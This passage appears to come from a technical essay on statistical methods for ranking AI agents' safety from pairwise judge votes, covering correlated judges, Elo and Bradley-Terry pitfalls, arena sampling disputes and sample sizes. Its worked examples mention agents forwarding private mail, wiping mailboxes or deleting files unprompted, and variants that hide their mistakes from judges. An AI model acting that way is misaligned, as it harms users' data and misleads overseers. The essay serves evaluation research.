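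| Agent | Judged by GPT-5-mini | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 63.8% | 57.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.3% | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 69.5% | 68.0% |

All three judges ranked the agents in the same order, so none placed its own model higher than the others did. Claude Haiku was the strictest judge, even of its own runs. But every judge rated the Claude agent at least 33 points safer than either of the others, so its first place was easy to decide. The GPT and Gemini agents were closer, 11.7 points apart according to GPT-5-mini and 5.7 according to Claude Haiku.

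Annotators can disagree on single runs and still rank agents in the same order. If two annotators are equally accurate, err independently and agree on 80 per cent of runs, each is right about 89 per cent of the time. If two agents truly failed on 20 and 60 per cent of tasks, such an annotator would report failure rates of about 27 and 58 per cent. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same provided that the annotator is equally likely to misjudge either agent.

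SafePro's judges also received written criteria for each task, which leave less room for differing values. In *LPS-Bench*, human annotators applying such criteria to agent trajectories disagreed on only 6 of 216. But a rating based on written criteria reflects the values of whoever wrote them.

The rating also depends on what the judges are asked. The annotators for *AgentBoundary* nearly always agreed on how risky tool calls were, but they gave identical scores for helpfulness only 49.6 per cent of the time. A vote on which run was "better" reflects judgements of helpfulness as well as risk.

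### Blind spots that judges share

When several judges agree, their agreement is strong evidence only if they would have made different mistakes. The effective number of judges measures how much independent information a panel provides:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, ten judges count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges count as 1.8, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2.

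Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Because the judges' errors were correlated (0.39), the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

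Across four data sets, established methods for reweighting judges closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. Although reweighting can reduce a poor judge's influence, it cannot add observations that no judge made.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem with stronger models and with safety in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 300 pairs of chatbot responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. Although the three models come from different companies, they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Individually, they were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 per cent.

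Treating such votes as independent also makes a difference between systems look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 pairs from one general-quality data set, with ten judges voting on each pair, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a test that counted each pair once.

Mixing strong and weak judges helped somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges on the safety pairs rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 67 to 71 per cent.

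These experiments used short texts. Agents give judges more opportunities to miss the same thing because, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, the evidence of harm in a long trajectory may be sparse, delayed or diluted by harmless steps. *StepShield* (2026) tested how well a language-model judge catches a misbehaving agent in time. The judge's score fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. It also scored lower when it saw the whole history (0.55) than when it saw only the five preceding steps (0.59).

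Suppose agent A forwards one private message in the middle of a 300-step mailbox clean-up, then finishes with a summary that looks accurate. Nine of ten judges overlook the forwarded message and prefer A's run to B's. If this happens on task after task, a rating model that weights judges by their estimated reliability will give the least weight to the judge who noticed it.

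## How much does the rating depend on which other systems are compared?

Adding a third agent can reverse the order of two others, even when the judges and tasks stay the same. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes exactly, this can happen only by chance. Fitting the model means choosing strengths that make each agent's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If one set of strengths gives the right probability for every pair, those totals match, apart from chance, regardless of which other agents are included or how often each pair is compared.

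In that case a newcomer affects the ratings in only two ways. First, it shifts the arbitrary zero point. If the average is fixed at 1,000, a weak newcomer raises the other agents' ratings without changing the gaps between them. Second, it makes the estimated gaps more precise, because votes on A against C and B against C help estimate the gap between A and B. If three agents are about equally strong and judges compare each pair 100 times, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between A and B is about ±56 points, compared with ±68 from the direct votes alone.

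### How a third agent reverses the order

Suppose judges prefer agent A to agent B 60 per cent of the time, which puts A 70 points ahead. The evaluator then adds agent C, which loses to B 90 per cent of the time but to A only 60 per cent. These votes don't fit the model. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1 and B's odds against C are 9 to 1, so A's odds against C should be 13.5 to 1, which means A should beat C 93 per cent of the time.

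With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 90 = 130, and C wins 50. Because every pair is compared equally often, the ratings follow the order of these totals. B now comes first with a rating of 1,076, followed by A with 1,051 and C with 873. Neither A nor B has changed, and judges still prefer A to B in direct comparisons.

Adding copies of C widens the gap. Five products built on the same model with similar instructions would have much the same effect.

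| Copies of C | A's wins | B's wins | B's lead in Elo points | Predicted votes for A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | −70 | 60% |
| 1 | 120 | 130 | 25 | 46% |
| 2 | 180 | 220 | 80 | 39% |
| 5 | 360 | 490 | 164 | 28% |
| 10 | 660 | 940 | 220 | 22% |

A wins 60 per cent of the votes against B in every row. As the number of copies grows, B's lead approaches 311 points, the gap implied by the votes against C alone.

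When preferences run in a circle, adding one copy of an agent is enough to decide which agent ranks first. Agent P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 20 votes to 10, and all three have a rating of 1,000. If the evaluator adds a second copy of P, R wins 50 of its 90 comparisons, each copy of P wins 45 and Q wins 40. R now ranks first because it beats both copies of P.

### What a reckless agent does to a safety rating

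In the mailbox case, A might be careful with private mail but sometimes delete messages permanently. B never deletes anything permanently but occasionally forwards private mail. On balance, judges consider A somewhat safer.

Suppose C is reckless about deletion. B looks much safer than C on almost every task, while A makes some of the same mistakes and so beats C less often. Adding C therefore gives deletion more influence on the rating, although nobody decided that deletion matters more than privacy.

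Adding another agent could put A back in first place. Suppose a fourth agent, D, leaks private mail and loses to A 90 per cent of the time and to B 60 per cent. A would then have 210 wins to B's 190. A developer could exploit this by entering a second, careless agent whose faults its main agent avoids and a rival partly shares. An evaluator could accidentally have the same effect by including a few old or deliberately unsafe agents to spread out the scale.

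### Uneven matchmaking

The number of times judges compare each pair of agents affects the ratings in the same way as the number of copies. If judges compare A with B 100 times and make m comparisons between each of them and C, A wins 60 + 0.6m comparisons and B wins 40 + 0.9m. A comes first if m is 66 or less, and B does if m is larger. If judges never compare A with B directly, B leads A by 311 points. If they never compare B with C, A leads B by 70.

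*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Chatbot Arena pairs models, using records of about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. Chatbot Arena rates the general quality of chatbots, not the safety of agents. Between January and March 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while those from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3 per cent.

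LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the arena deliberately shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This is reasonable for a public website, but it makes a model's rating depend heavily on how it performs against the current leaders.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that removing 0.003 per cent of Chatbot Arena's votes can change which model ranks first. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose which votes to remove rather than removing them at random.

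### Retiring old models

A retired model gets no new comparisons, but its old results still affect the ratings. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. This affected 80 per cent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 per cent of open ones.

Retiring a model distorts the ratings most when the tasks are changing. In a simulation, four models fought 1,000 battles mostly on one type of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B had a 90 per cent chance of beating model D on the first type but a 20 per cent chance on the second. When D retired after the first phase, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses. B and C finished higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models stayed.

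The share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. The tasks in an arena for agents would probably change faster, as users move from having agents tidy mailboxes to letting them make purchases.

In another simulation, seven models with known strengths were compared in 2,000 battles. The ratings recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but ranked the bottom four models in the wrong order when only a few pairs could. The simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the error came from too little information linking the models, not from the kind of mismatch with the formula that puts B above A.

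### The dispute over private testing

Developers also influence the comparison set by choosing which of their models to enter. A developer could test many variants and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because the researchers matched anonymous models to developers by asking each model who had made it.

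Picking the best score inflates it even if all the variants are identical. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the variants' estimated strengths, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

for any single variant k, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that benefited from luck. For identical copies with independent, bell-shaped errors and a standard error of s, the expected gain is about 0.56s with 2 copies, 1.54s with 10 and 2.25s with 50.

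The researchers tried this on the real arena. Two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected that the identical copies' intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

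The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

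LMArena's figure is plausible for identical copies. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched models, s is about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would gain about 14. The Aya copies had fewer votes and an s of about 11, so the best of 27 would gain about 22. The gain can be larger when the variants really differ, but part of it is then genuine, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing. The benefit is less certain for a safety rating, because a developer who picks the winner from 27 variants of an agent may get the one that makes the fewest mistakes or the one that best hides its mistakes.

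More testing also gives developers more data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to live votes.

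LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if LMArena had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

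Some of the arena's rules have since changed. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several allowed, as capacity permits |
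| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, not to favor some providers | Public models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list of models retired from battles |

If a developer tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes help correct for luck in the original score, but developers still don't have to reveal the variants they rejected.

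A model listed on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must also be identical to the version the developer releases. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that an arena statement, quoted by Willison (2025), called "a customized model to optimize for human preference". For agents, a similar rule would have to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model.

Arena also reweights the votes, which it says keeps the scores unbiased no matter how it samples the models. Reweighting can correct for some pairs of listed models being compared more often than others, but not for the choice of which models to list. In the worked example, B passed A even though every pair had the same number of votes.

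### Four algorithms, one set of votes

The choice of algorithm matters most when comparisons are spread unevenly across systems. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) ranked chatbots from two sets of human votes on general quality, using Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain repeatedly moves between models, usually toward the winner of a randomly chosen match, and ranks the models by how often it visits them.

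| | Chatbot Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 57 | 11 |
| Votes | 244,978 | 2,858 |
| Matches per model | 954–30,416 | 501–529 |
| Rank correlation between algorithms | 0.74–0.94 | 0.89–0.99 |

On the balanced SLAM data, all four rankings stayed close to a simple ranking by win rate. They differed more on the uneven Chatbot Arena data, though the larger number of models may be part of the reason.

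No algorithm did best on every test. On the Chatbot Arena data, Bradley-Terry was best at keeping trios of models in the order that the direct votes implied, while Elo was best at predicting unseen results. Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo because its results change with the step size K. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven data sets and Bradley-Terry for most others. An evaluator with a handful of agents can avoid much of the problem by comparing every pair equally often.

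Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) are more favorable to Elo. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, they measured how quickly different methods approached a known ranking as results came in, and found Elo consistently reliable despite its theoretical failings. Soft Condorcet Optimization, the method that always puts a head-to-head winner first, did about as well on simulated data and significantly better on agents that play Atari games. These tests concerned skill at games rather than safety.

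### Voting rules

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposes Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter. For Atari agents, each game's vote is a ranking of the agents by average score, and a voting rule combines these rankings. In the worked example, a rule that counts how many opponents each agent beats would put A first, because A beats both B and C. Adding copies of C would still leave A first.

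The drawback of rankings is that they leave out how much better one agent did than another. A task on which one agent wiped the mailbox and another did well counts the same as a task on which the two barely differed.

A voting rule can't remove every effect of the other agents either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule for combining rankings that always orders two options solely by how voters ranked those two must either sometimes override a unanimous preference or always follow one voter. An evaluator can still choose a rule that resists particular problems, such as the effect of adding copies of an agent.

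### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging, which prevents copies of an agent from affecting the ratings. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose an agent, and the payoff is the margin between those agents in direct votes. A player can choose at random from a mix of agents. The method uses a mix that no agent beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium, and if there are several, it uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's rating is its average margin against that mix.

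For A, B and C, the mix consists of A alone. A scores 0, and B and C each score −20 percentage points, because each loses to A by 60 to 40. Ten more copies of C would leave the ratings of A and B unchanged. For P, Q and R, the mix gives each agent a third, and a second copy of P would share P's third. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovered and more general form of an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, and that some later extensions do not guarantee protection against copies.

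One drawback is that B and C receive the same rating in this example even though judges prefer B to C 90 per cent of the time, because only the votes against A count. The ratings can also change abruptly. If A's share of the votes against B fell from 51 to 49 per cent, B would replace A in the mix, and C's rating would drop from −20 to −80 even though no votes about C had changed.

Nash averaging can also compare agents with tasks instead of with one another, and copies of a task then have no effect either. Fifty near-identical newsletter clean-ups would not outweigh one test involving private mail. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the ratings may then rest on a few tasks, and that an evaluator cannot give important tasks more weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* itself acknowledges that the method takes control away from the user. This is a serious drawback for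 safety, because an evaluator may have good reason to care more about leaked passwords than lost newsletters.

### Fixed opponents and the full win matrix

An evaluator can also compare every agent with the same fixed set of reference agents. Each agent's rating then depends only on its own results against them, so adding new agents cannot change it. The choice of references still affects the ratings, as it does with a single baseline. If C were the only reference, B would lead A by 311 points.

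References also become less useful as agents improve. An agent that beats a reference 98 per cent of the time is rated 676 points above it, and one that wins 99 per cent of the time is rated 798 points above it. A hundred votes cannot tell the two agents apart. The evaluator then has to add stronger references and compare them with the old ones to keep all the ratings on the same scale.

The most direct remedy is to publish the full win matrix, a table of how often each agent beat each of the others. A new agent adds a row and a column but changes none of the existing entries. Someone choosing between A and B can look up the 60 per cent and ignore C.

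A full win matrix needs many votes because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index covering 27 models in 90,000 real agent sessions, with failures that included deleting files without permission. A win matrix for 27 models would have 351 entries and need 10,530 votes at 30 votes per entry. With 30 votes, an entry of 60 per cent would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If evaluators publish a Bradley-Terry rating alongside the matrix, they can also refit the rating with each agent left out in turn and report any pair whose order changes.

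## How many tasks does it take to tell two agents apart?

An evaluator who sees agent A win 18 of 30 comparisons cannot tell whether A is safer or was lucky. The number of additional comparisons needed to find out depends on the size of the gap between the agents, how many different tasks the comparisons cover, and how often the two agents behave differently.

### The standard error of an Elo gap

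Suppose judges compare A and B on n separate tasks, with one vote per task and no ties, and A wins a share p of them. The estimated gap is

gap = 173.7 × ln(p / (1 − p))

If the evaluator repeated the test with new tasks, p would vary with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in p changes ln(p/(1 − p)) by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the gap is

173.7 / √(n × p(1 − p))

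For evenly matched agents p is 0.5, and the standard error is 347/√n points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 197 points with 12 comparisons and 108 points with 40. Halving the interval takes four times as many comparisons. Measuring the gap between lopsided agents with the same precision takes more comparisons than for evenly matched ones, 2.8 times as many if A wins 90 per cent of the time.

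### Planning for a given gap

Researchers commonly plan for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that a real gap of the chosen size will produce a significant result 80 per cent of the time, while two equal agents will produce one only 5 per cent of the time. If p is the win rate that the gap implies, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

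| True gap | Win rate | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 76% | 27 |
| 100 points | 64% | 98 |
| 50 points | 57% | 380 |
| 25 points | 54% | 1,520 |

A comparison is decisive if it doesn't end in a tie. If judges declare ties on half the tasks, the evaluator needs twice as many tasks to get the same number of decisive comparisons.

Small tests miss most real gaps and exaggerate the ones they find. With 12 decisive comparisons, an agent must win at least 10 for a significant result. If the true gap is 100 points, that happens about 14 per cent of the time. A 10–2 result corresponds to a gap of 280 points, so every significant result would put the gap at nearly three times its true size or more.

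The usual formulas also give intervals that are too narrow on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, 95 per cent intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For a single success rate, *Position* recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For a 10–2 result, the Wilson interval runs from 55 to 95 per cent, which corresponds to a rating gap of 36 to 523 Elo points.

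### More votes on the same tasks

If an evaluator has only 20 tasks and asks ten judges to vote on each, the result is 200 votes, but the ten votes on each task are about the same two runs. If B deleted the lease in its run, most of the judges will vote for A, and even if they are all right, the evaluator has learned how the agents behaved in only one mailbox.

The formula for the effective number of judges applies to votes on a task too. If two votes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 votes are worth

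200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 36

independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges would raise this only to 40. The table shows what the same 200 votes are worth when spread over more tasks, with intervals for evenly matched agents.

| Tasks | Judges per task | Effective votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 36 | ±113 points |
| 40 | 5 | 67 | ±83 points |
| 100 | 2 | 133 | ±59 points |
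| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±48 points |

Running the agents again on the same tasks helps in a different way. Extra judges average out disagreement about a given pair of runs, but an agent that wiped a mailbox on one run might have stopped to ask on the next. For tests that score each answer, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average difference between two models as

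(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true difference varies from task to task, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary from run to run, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. An unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the ω² term shrinks only when the evaluator adds tasks.

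Repeat runs may still be worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests of skill such as coding and mathematics, and found that run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. It was about six times as large for two versions of a model in training, tested on 500 software tasks. This may not hold for safety tests. If an agent wipes only mailboxes with an unusual folder structure, running it ten times on ordinary mailboxes will not reveal the problem.

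### Resampling whole tasks

An ordinary bootstrap draws single votes, so it would treat the 200 votes on 20 tasks as independent and report an interval of about ±48 points instead of ±113. To correct this, the bootstrap should draw 20 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all ten votes on each, and refit the ratings. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that resamples whole groups in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

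Similar tasks also belong in the same group. If an evaluator generates five mailboxes from one template, an agent that mishandles the first will probably mishandle the rest. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without grouping the questions by passage.

Resampling tasks shows how the rating might change with new tasks, but not with new judges. If the same ten people vote on every task, the evaluator should resample the judges as well.

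A formula can replace the resampling. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, use one to rate 21 language models as judges of conversations, not as agents. Each judge reads two conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. It wins if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and otherwise the pair of conversations wins. A Bradley-Terry fit then places the judges and the conversation pairs on one scale. Because an ambiguous pair can fool many judges at once, the researchers treat all the verdicts on a pair as one cluster. The variances of the strengths are the diagonal entries of

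V = I⁺ B I⁺

The matrix I measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the strengths move away from their best-fitting values, and I⁺ is its inverse, adapted because the strengths have an arbitrary zero point. B measures how much the votes differ from the model's predictions. The cluster-robust calculation adds up the prediction errors within each cluster before squaring, whereas an ordinary one squares each vote's error separately.

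In the mailbox case, each task would be a cluster. Suppose the model gives A and B equal chances on a task and all ten judges vote for A. Each vote then has an error of 0.5. Without clustering, each error is squared before they are added, which gives 2.5. With clustering, the errors are added first, and their sum of 5 is squared to give 25, so the task contributes ten times as much to the uncertainty. If the judges instead split five to five, the errors cancel and the task contributes nothing.

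Even with 652 conversation pairs, the intervals in *RankJudge* are wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the judges with a rating of 1,959 ± 80, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867 ± 65. On the 240 pairs about machine learning, Gemini's interval is ±156. The overall order is much more stable, because the judges' ratings span nearly 1,200 points. A ranking based on a random tenth of the verdicts had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking.

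In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, cluster-adjusted intervals were also too narrow on small sets of questions, so an evaluator with 20 tasks should treat the width of such an interval as a minimum.

The choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53 to 70 per cent too small in applications to safety and political ideology. If a rating's interval were too narrow by the same proportion, a reported ±50 points should be between ±106 and ±167. Collecting more votes with the same judge and instructions makes the problem worse, because it narrows the interval without reducing this error.

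### Rare harms

Agents that seldom cause harm are especially hard to tell apart. Suppose A fails on 1 per cent of tasks and B on 3 per cent, independently of each other. The chance that exactly one of them fails on a given task is

0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.039

In a test of 100 tasks, about four are therefore discordant, meaning that exactly one agent fails. On average, B fails three of these and A fails one. Both agents behave safely on almost all of the other 96.

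If the evaluator has labels for the failures, McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that only A fails with the number that only B fails, and ignores the rest. Four of these discordant tasks are too few for a significant result, because even with five, equal agents have a 6 per cent chance of a 5–0 split in one direction or the other. The evaluator would need about 28 discordant tasks for 80 per cent power, which means about 700 tasks in total. The total falls to about 400 if B fails every task that A fails, because then all the discordant tasks count against B.

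Without labels, the rating depends on how judges vote on the 96 uneventful tasks. The table assumes they vote correctly on the four discordant ones.

| Votes on the 96 uneventful tasks | Result, A–B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ties, counted as half a win each | 51–49 | 7 points |
| Ties, left out | 3–1 | 191 points |
| Judges prefer B's style 55% of the time | 46–54 | −26 points |

The first two rows describe the same votes. In the third row, B, the more dangerous agent, wins because judges had to choose and used something other than safety to decide. Adding tasks would only make this wrong result look more certain. With about 1,400 tasks, the evaluator would have an 80 per cent chance of finding B significantly "safer".

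Judges should therefore be free to declare a tie when neither run was less safe, and the evaluator should publish the number of decisive votes next to the rating. The evaluator could also use harder tasks. If these raised the failure rates to 10 and 30 per cent, about 60 tasks would be enough instead of 700. But the result would apply to those hard tasks, and the agents could rank differently in ordinary use.

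### What twelve safety scenarios can detect

ClawProBench tests language models as OpenClaw agents, the kind of assistant that Summer Yue had connected to her inbox. Its safety section has 12 scenarios, including one in which the agent must refuse to reveal a secret that would help complete a task. Each model attempts each scenario three times, and the leaderboard has 58 entries. The benchmark scores each agent separately, but its published results show what a pairwise comparison on the same scenarios could achieve.

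Suppose judges compared two of the agents once on each scenario, with no ties. If the agents were evenly matched, the interval would be about ±197 points. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the safer agent would have to be about 330 points better, which means winning 87 per cent of comparisons. Using all three attempts would give 36 comparisons, but if those on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval would still be ±160 points.

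Ties would make the test weaker. ClawProBench also reports how many entries achieved a strict pass on each scenario. No entry did so on four of the 12, so at most eight scenarios can separate two agents by this measure. The pass counts on those eight range from 5 to 47 and imply that two entries chosen at random differ on 3.1 scenarios on average. A significant result would require at least six differences, all in favor of the same agent.

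The top three safety scores are 68.4, 68.3 and 68.2 out of 100, too close for 12 scenarios to establish their order. Individual failures can be more informative than the totals. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite failed the secret-refusal scenario on all three attempts but scored 65.1 overall, just above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 65.0 with no explicit safety failures.

Other tests of agents are similarly small. *Your Agent, Their Asset* covers 12 attack scenarios, and BenchFlow's *ClawsBench* has 44 tasks, only some of them about safety. Even with 44 comparisons, the interval would be about ±103 Elo points.

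### Testing many pairs

The 58 entries on the ClawProBench leaderboard form 1,653 pairs. If all the agents were equally safe, testing each pair with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still produce about 83 false differences.

Holm's correction guards against this by keeping the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent. The evaluator computes a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of a result at least as lopsided if the two agents were equal, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 36 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once a p-value misses its limit, the evaluator treats that pair and all later ones as undecided.

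Chandrahas applied the correction to published scores of nine models on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 percentage points over GPT-4o. His analysis may have missed some real differences because he had only total scores and could not compare the models question by question.

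The correction makes it harder for small tests to tell agents apart. With nine agents, detecting a 100-point gap takes about 200 comparisons per pair instead of 98 if the gap has to pass the strictest limit. With 58 agents and 12 scenarios, no pair could pass, because even a 12–0 sweep has a p-value of 0.0005, while the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00003. An agent would need 17 wins in a row to pass.

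An evaluator can avoid most of these extra tasks by choosing the important comparisons in advance. A developer who only wants to know whether a new version is safer than the old one is testing one pair and needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The interval should be for the gap between the two versions. As Wang points out, an arena that gives one interval per model mixes the direct comparisons with results against all the other models.

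### Two votes out of 57,477

The order of two closely rated models can depend on a handful of votes, even in a very large data set. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. The method estimates how much each vote adds to the gap between two models' ratings, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings to confirm the change. All the arenas in the table measure general quality rather than safety.

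| Arena | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model votes | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, language-model votes | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

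In Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each one lowers the rating more than a loss to an equal would. Without them, this version moved into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Removing three votes was enough to change the top five.

The finding mainly shows how close the leading models were, and two models this close should count as tied. The researchers suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because experts voted on carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also had only six models, which may have left a larger gap between the top two.

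For a safety rating, the same method can identify the trajectories most worth rechecking. When a good agent loses to a much weaker one, the vote may have been careless, or the agent may have made a rare harmful mistake, such as wiping the mailbox. The evaluator has to read the trajectory before deciding whether to keep the vote.

### Choosing the next comparison

Evaluators need fewer votes if they choose pairs as results come in. If p is the probability that one agent beats the other, the information a comparison provides about the gap in their ratings is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when the agents are evenly matched. When one agent wins 90 per cent of the time, a comparison provides 36 per cent as much information as it would between evenly matched agents, and at 99 per cent it provides only 4 per cent as much. This is why the intervals in *RankJudge* are widest for the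 best and worst judges, whose results were mostly one-sided. Xu and colleagues' tournament gets more information from each comparison by pairing each newcomer with opponents close to its current rating.

With agents, the evaluator can also save the judges' time. A program can compare the final states of the two mailboxes and the lists of actions, and send the judges only the tasks where these differ in a way that might matter. The skipped tasks still have to count as ties, or the agents will seem to differ more often than they do.

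An evaluator who stops as soon as a result looks significant is more likely to find a difference that isn't there. If the evaluator checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first positive result, two equal agents will appear different about 19 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of comparisons in advance or using a test designed for repeated checks.

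### Conformal intervals

Adding tasks also doesn't reveal how far a language-model judge's ratings are from the ratings people would give. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) estimates this gap using models that people have already rated. It uses 55 chatbots from Chatbot Arena and eight language-model judges, and the votes were again about general quality.

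They first improved the ratings themselves. When they turned each judge's scores into plain wins, losses and ties, the resulting Elo ratings differed from the human ones by 45.9 points on average. The order was mostly right, but the scale was stretched, with strong models too high and weak ones too low. A plain win treats a score of 9 against 8 the same as 8 against 2. Kargi and Salinas instead gave each comparison the value

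1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

where s is the difference between the two scores and β is a number fitted to human votes on other models. With β at 0.5, a 9–8 verdict counts as 0.62 of a win and an 8–2 verdict as 0.95. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order.

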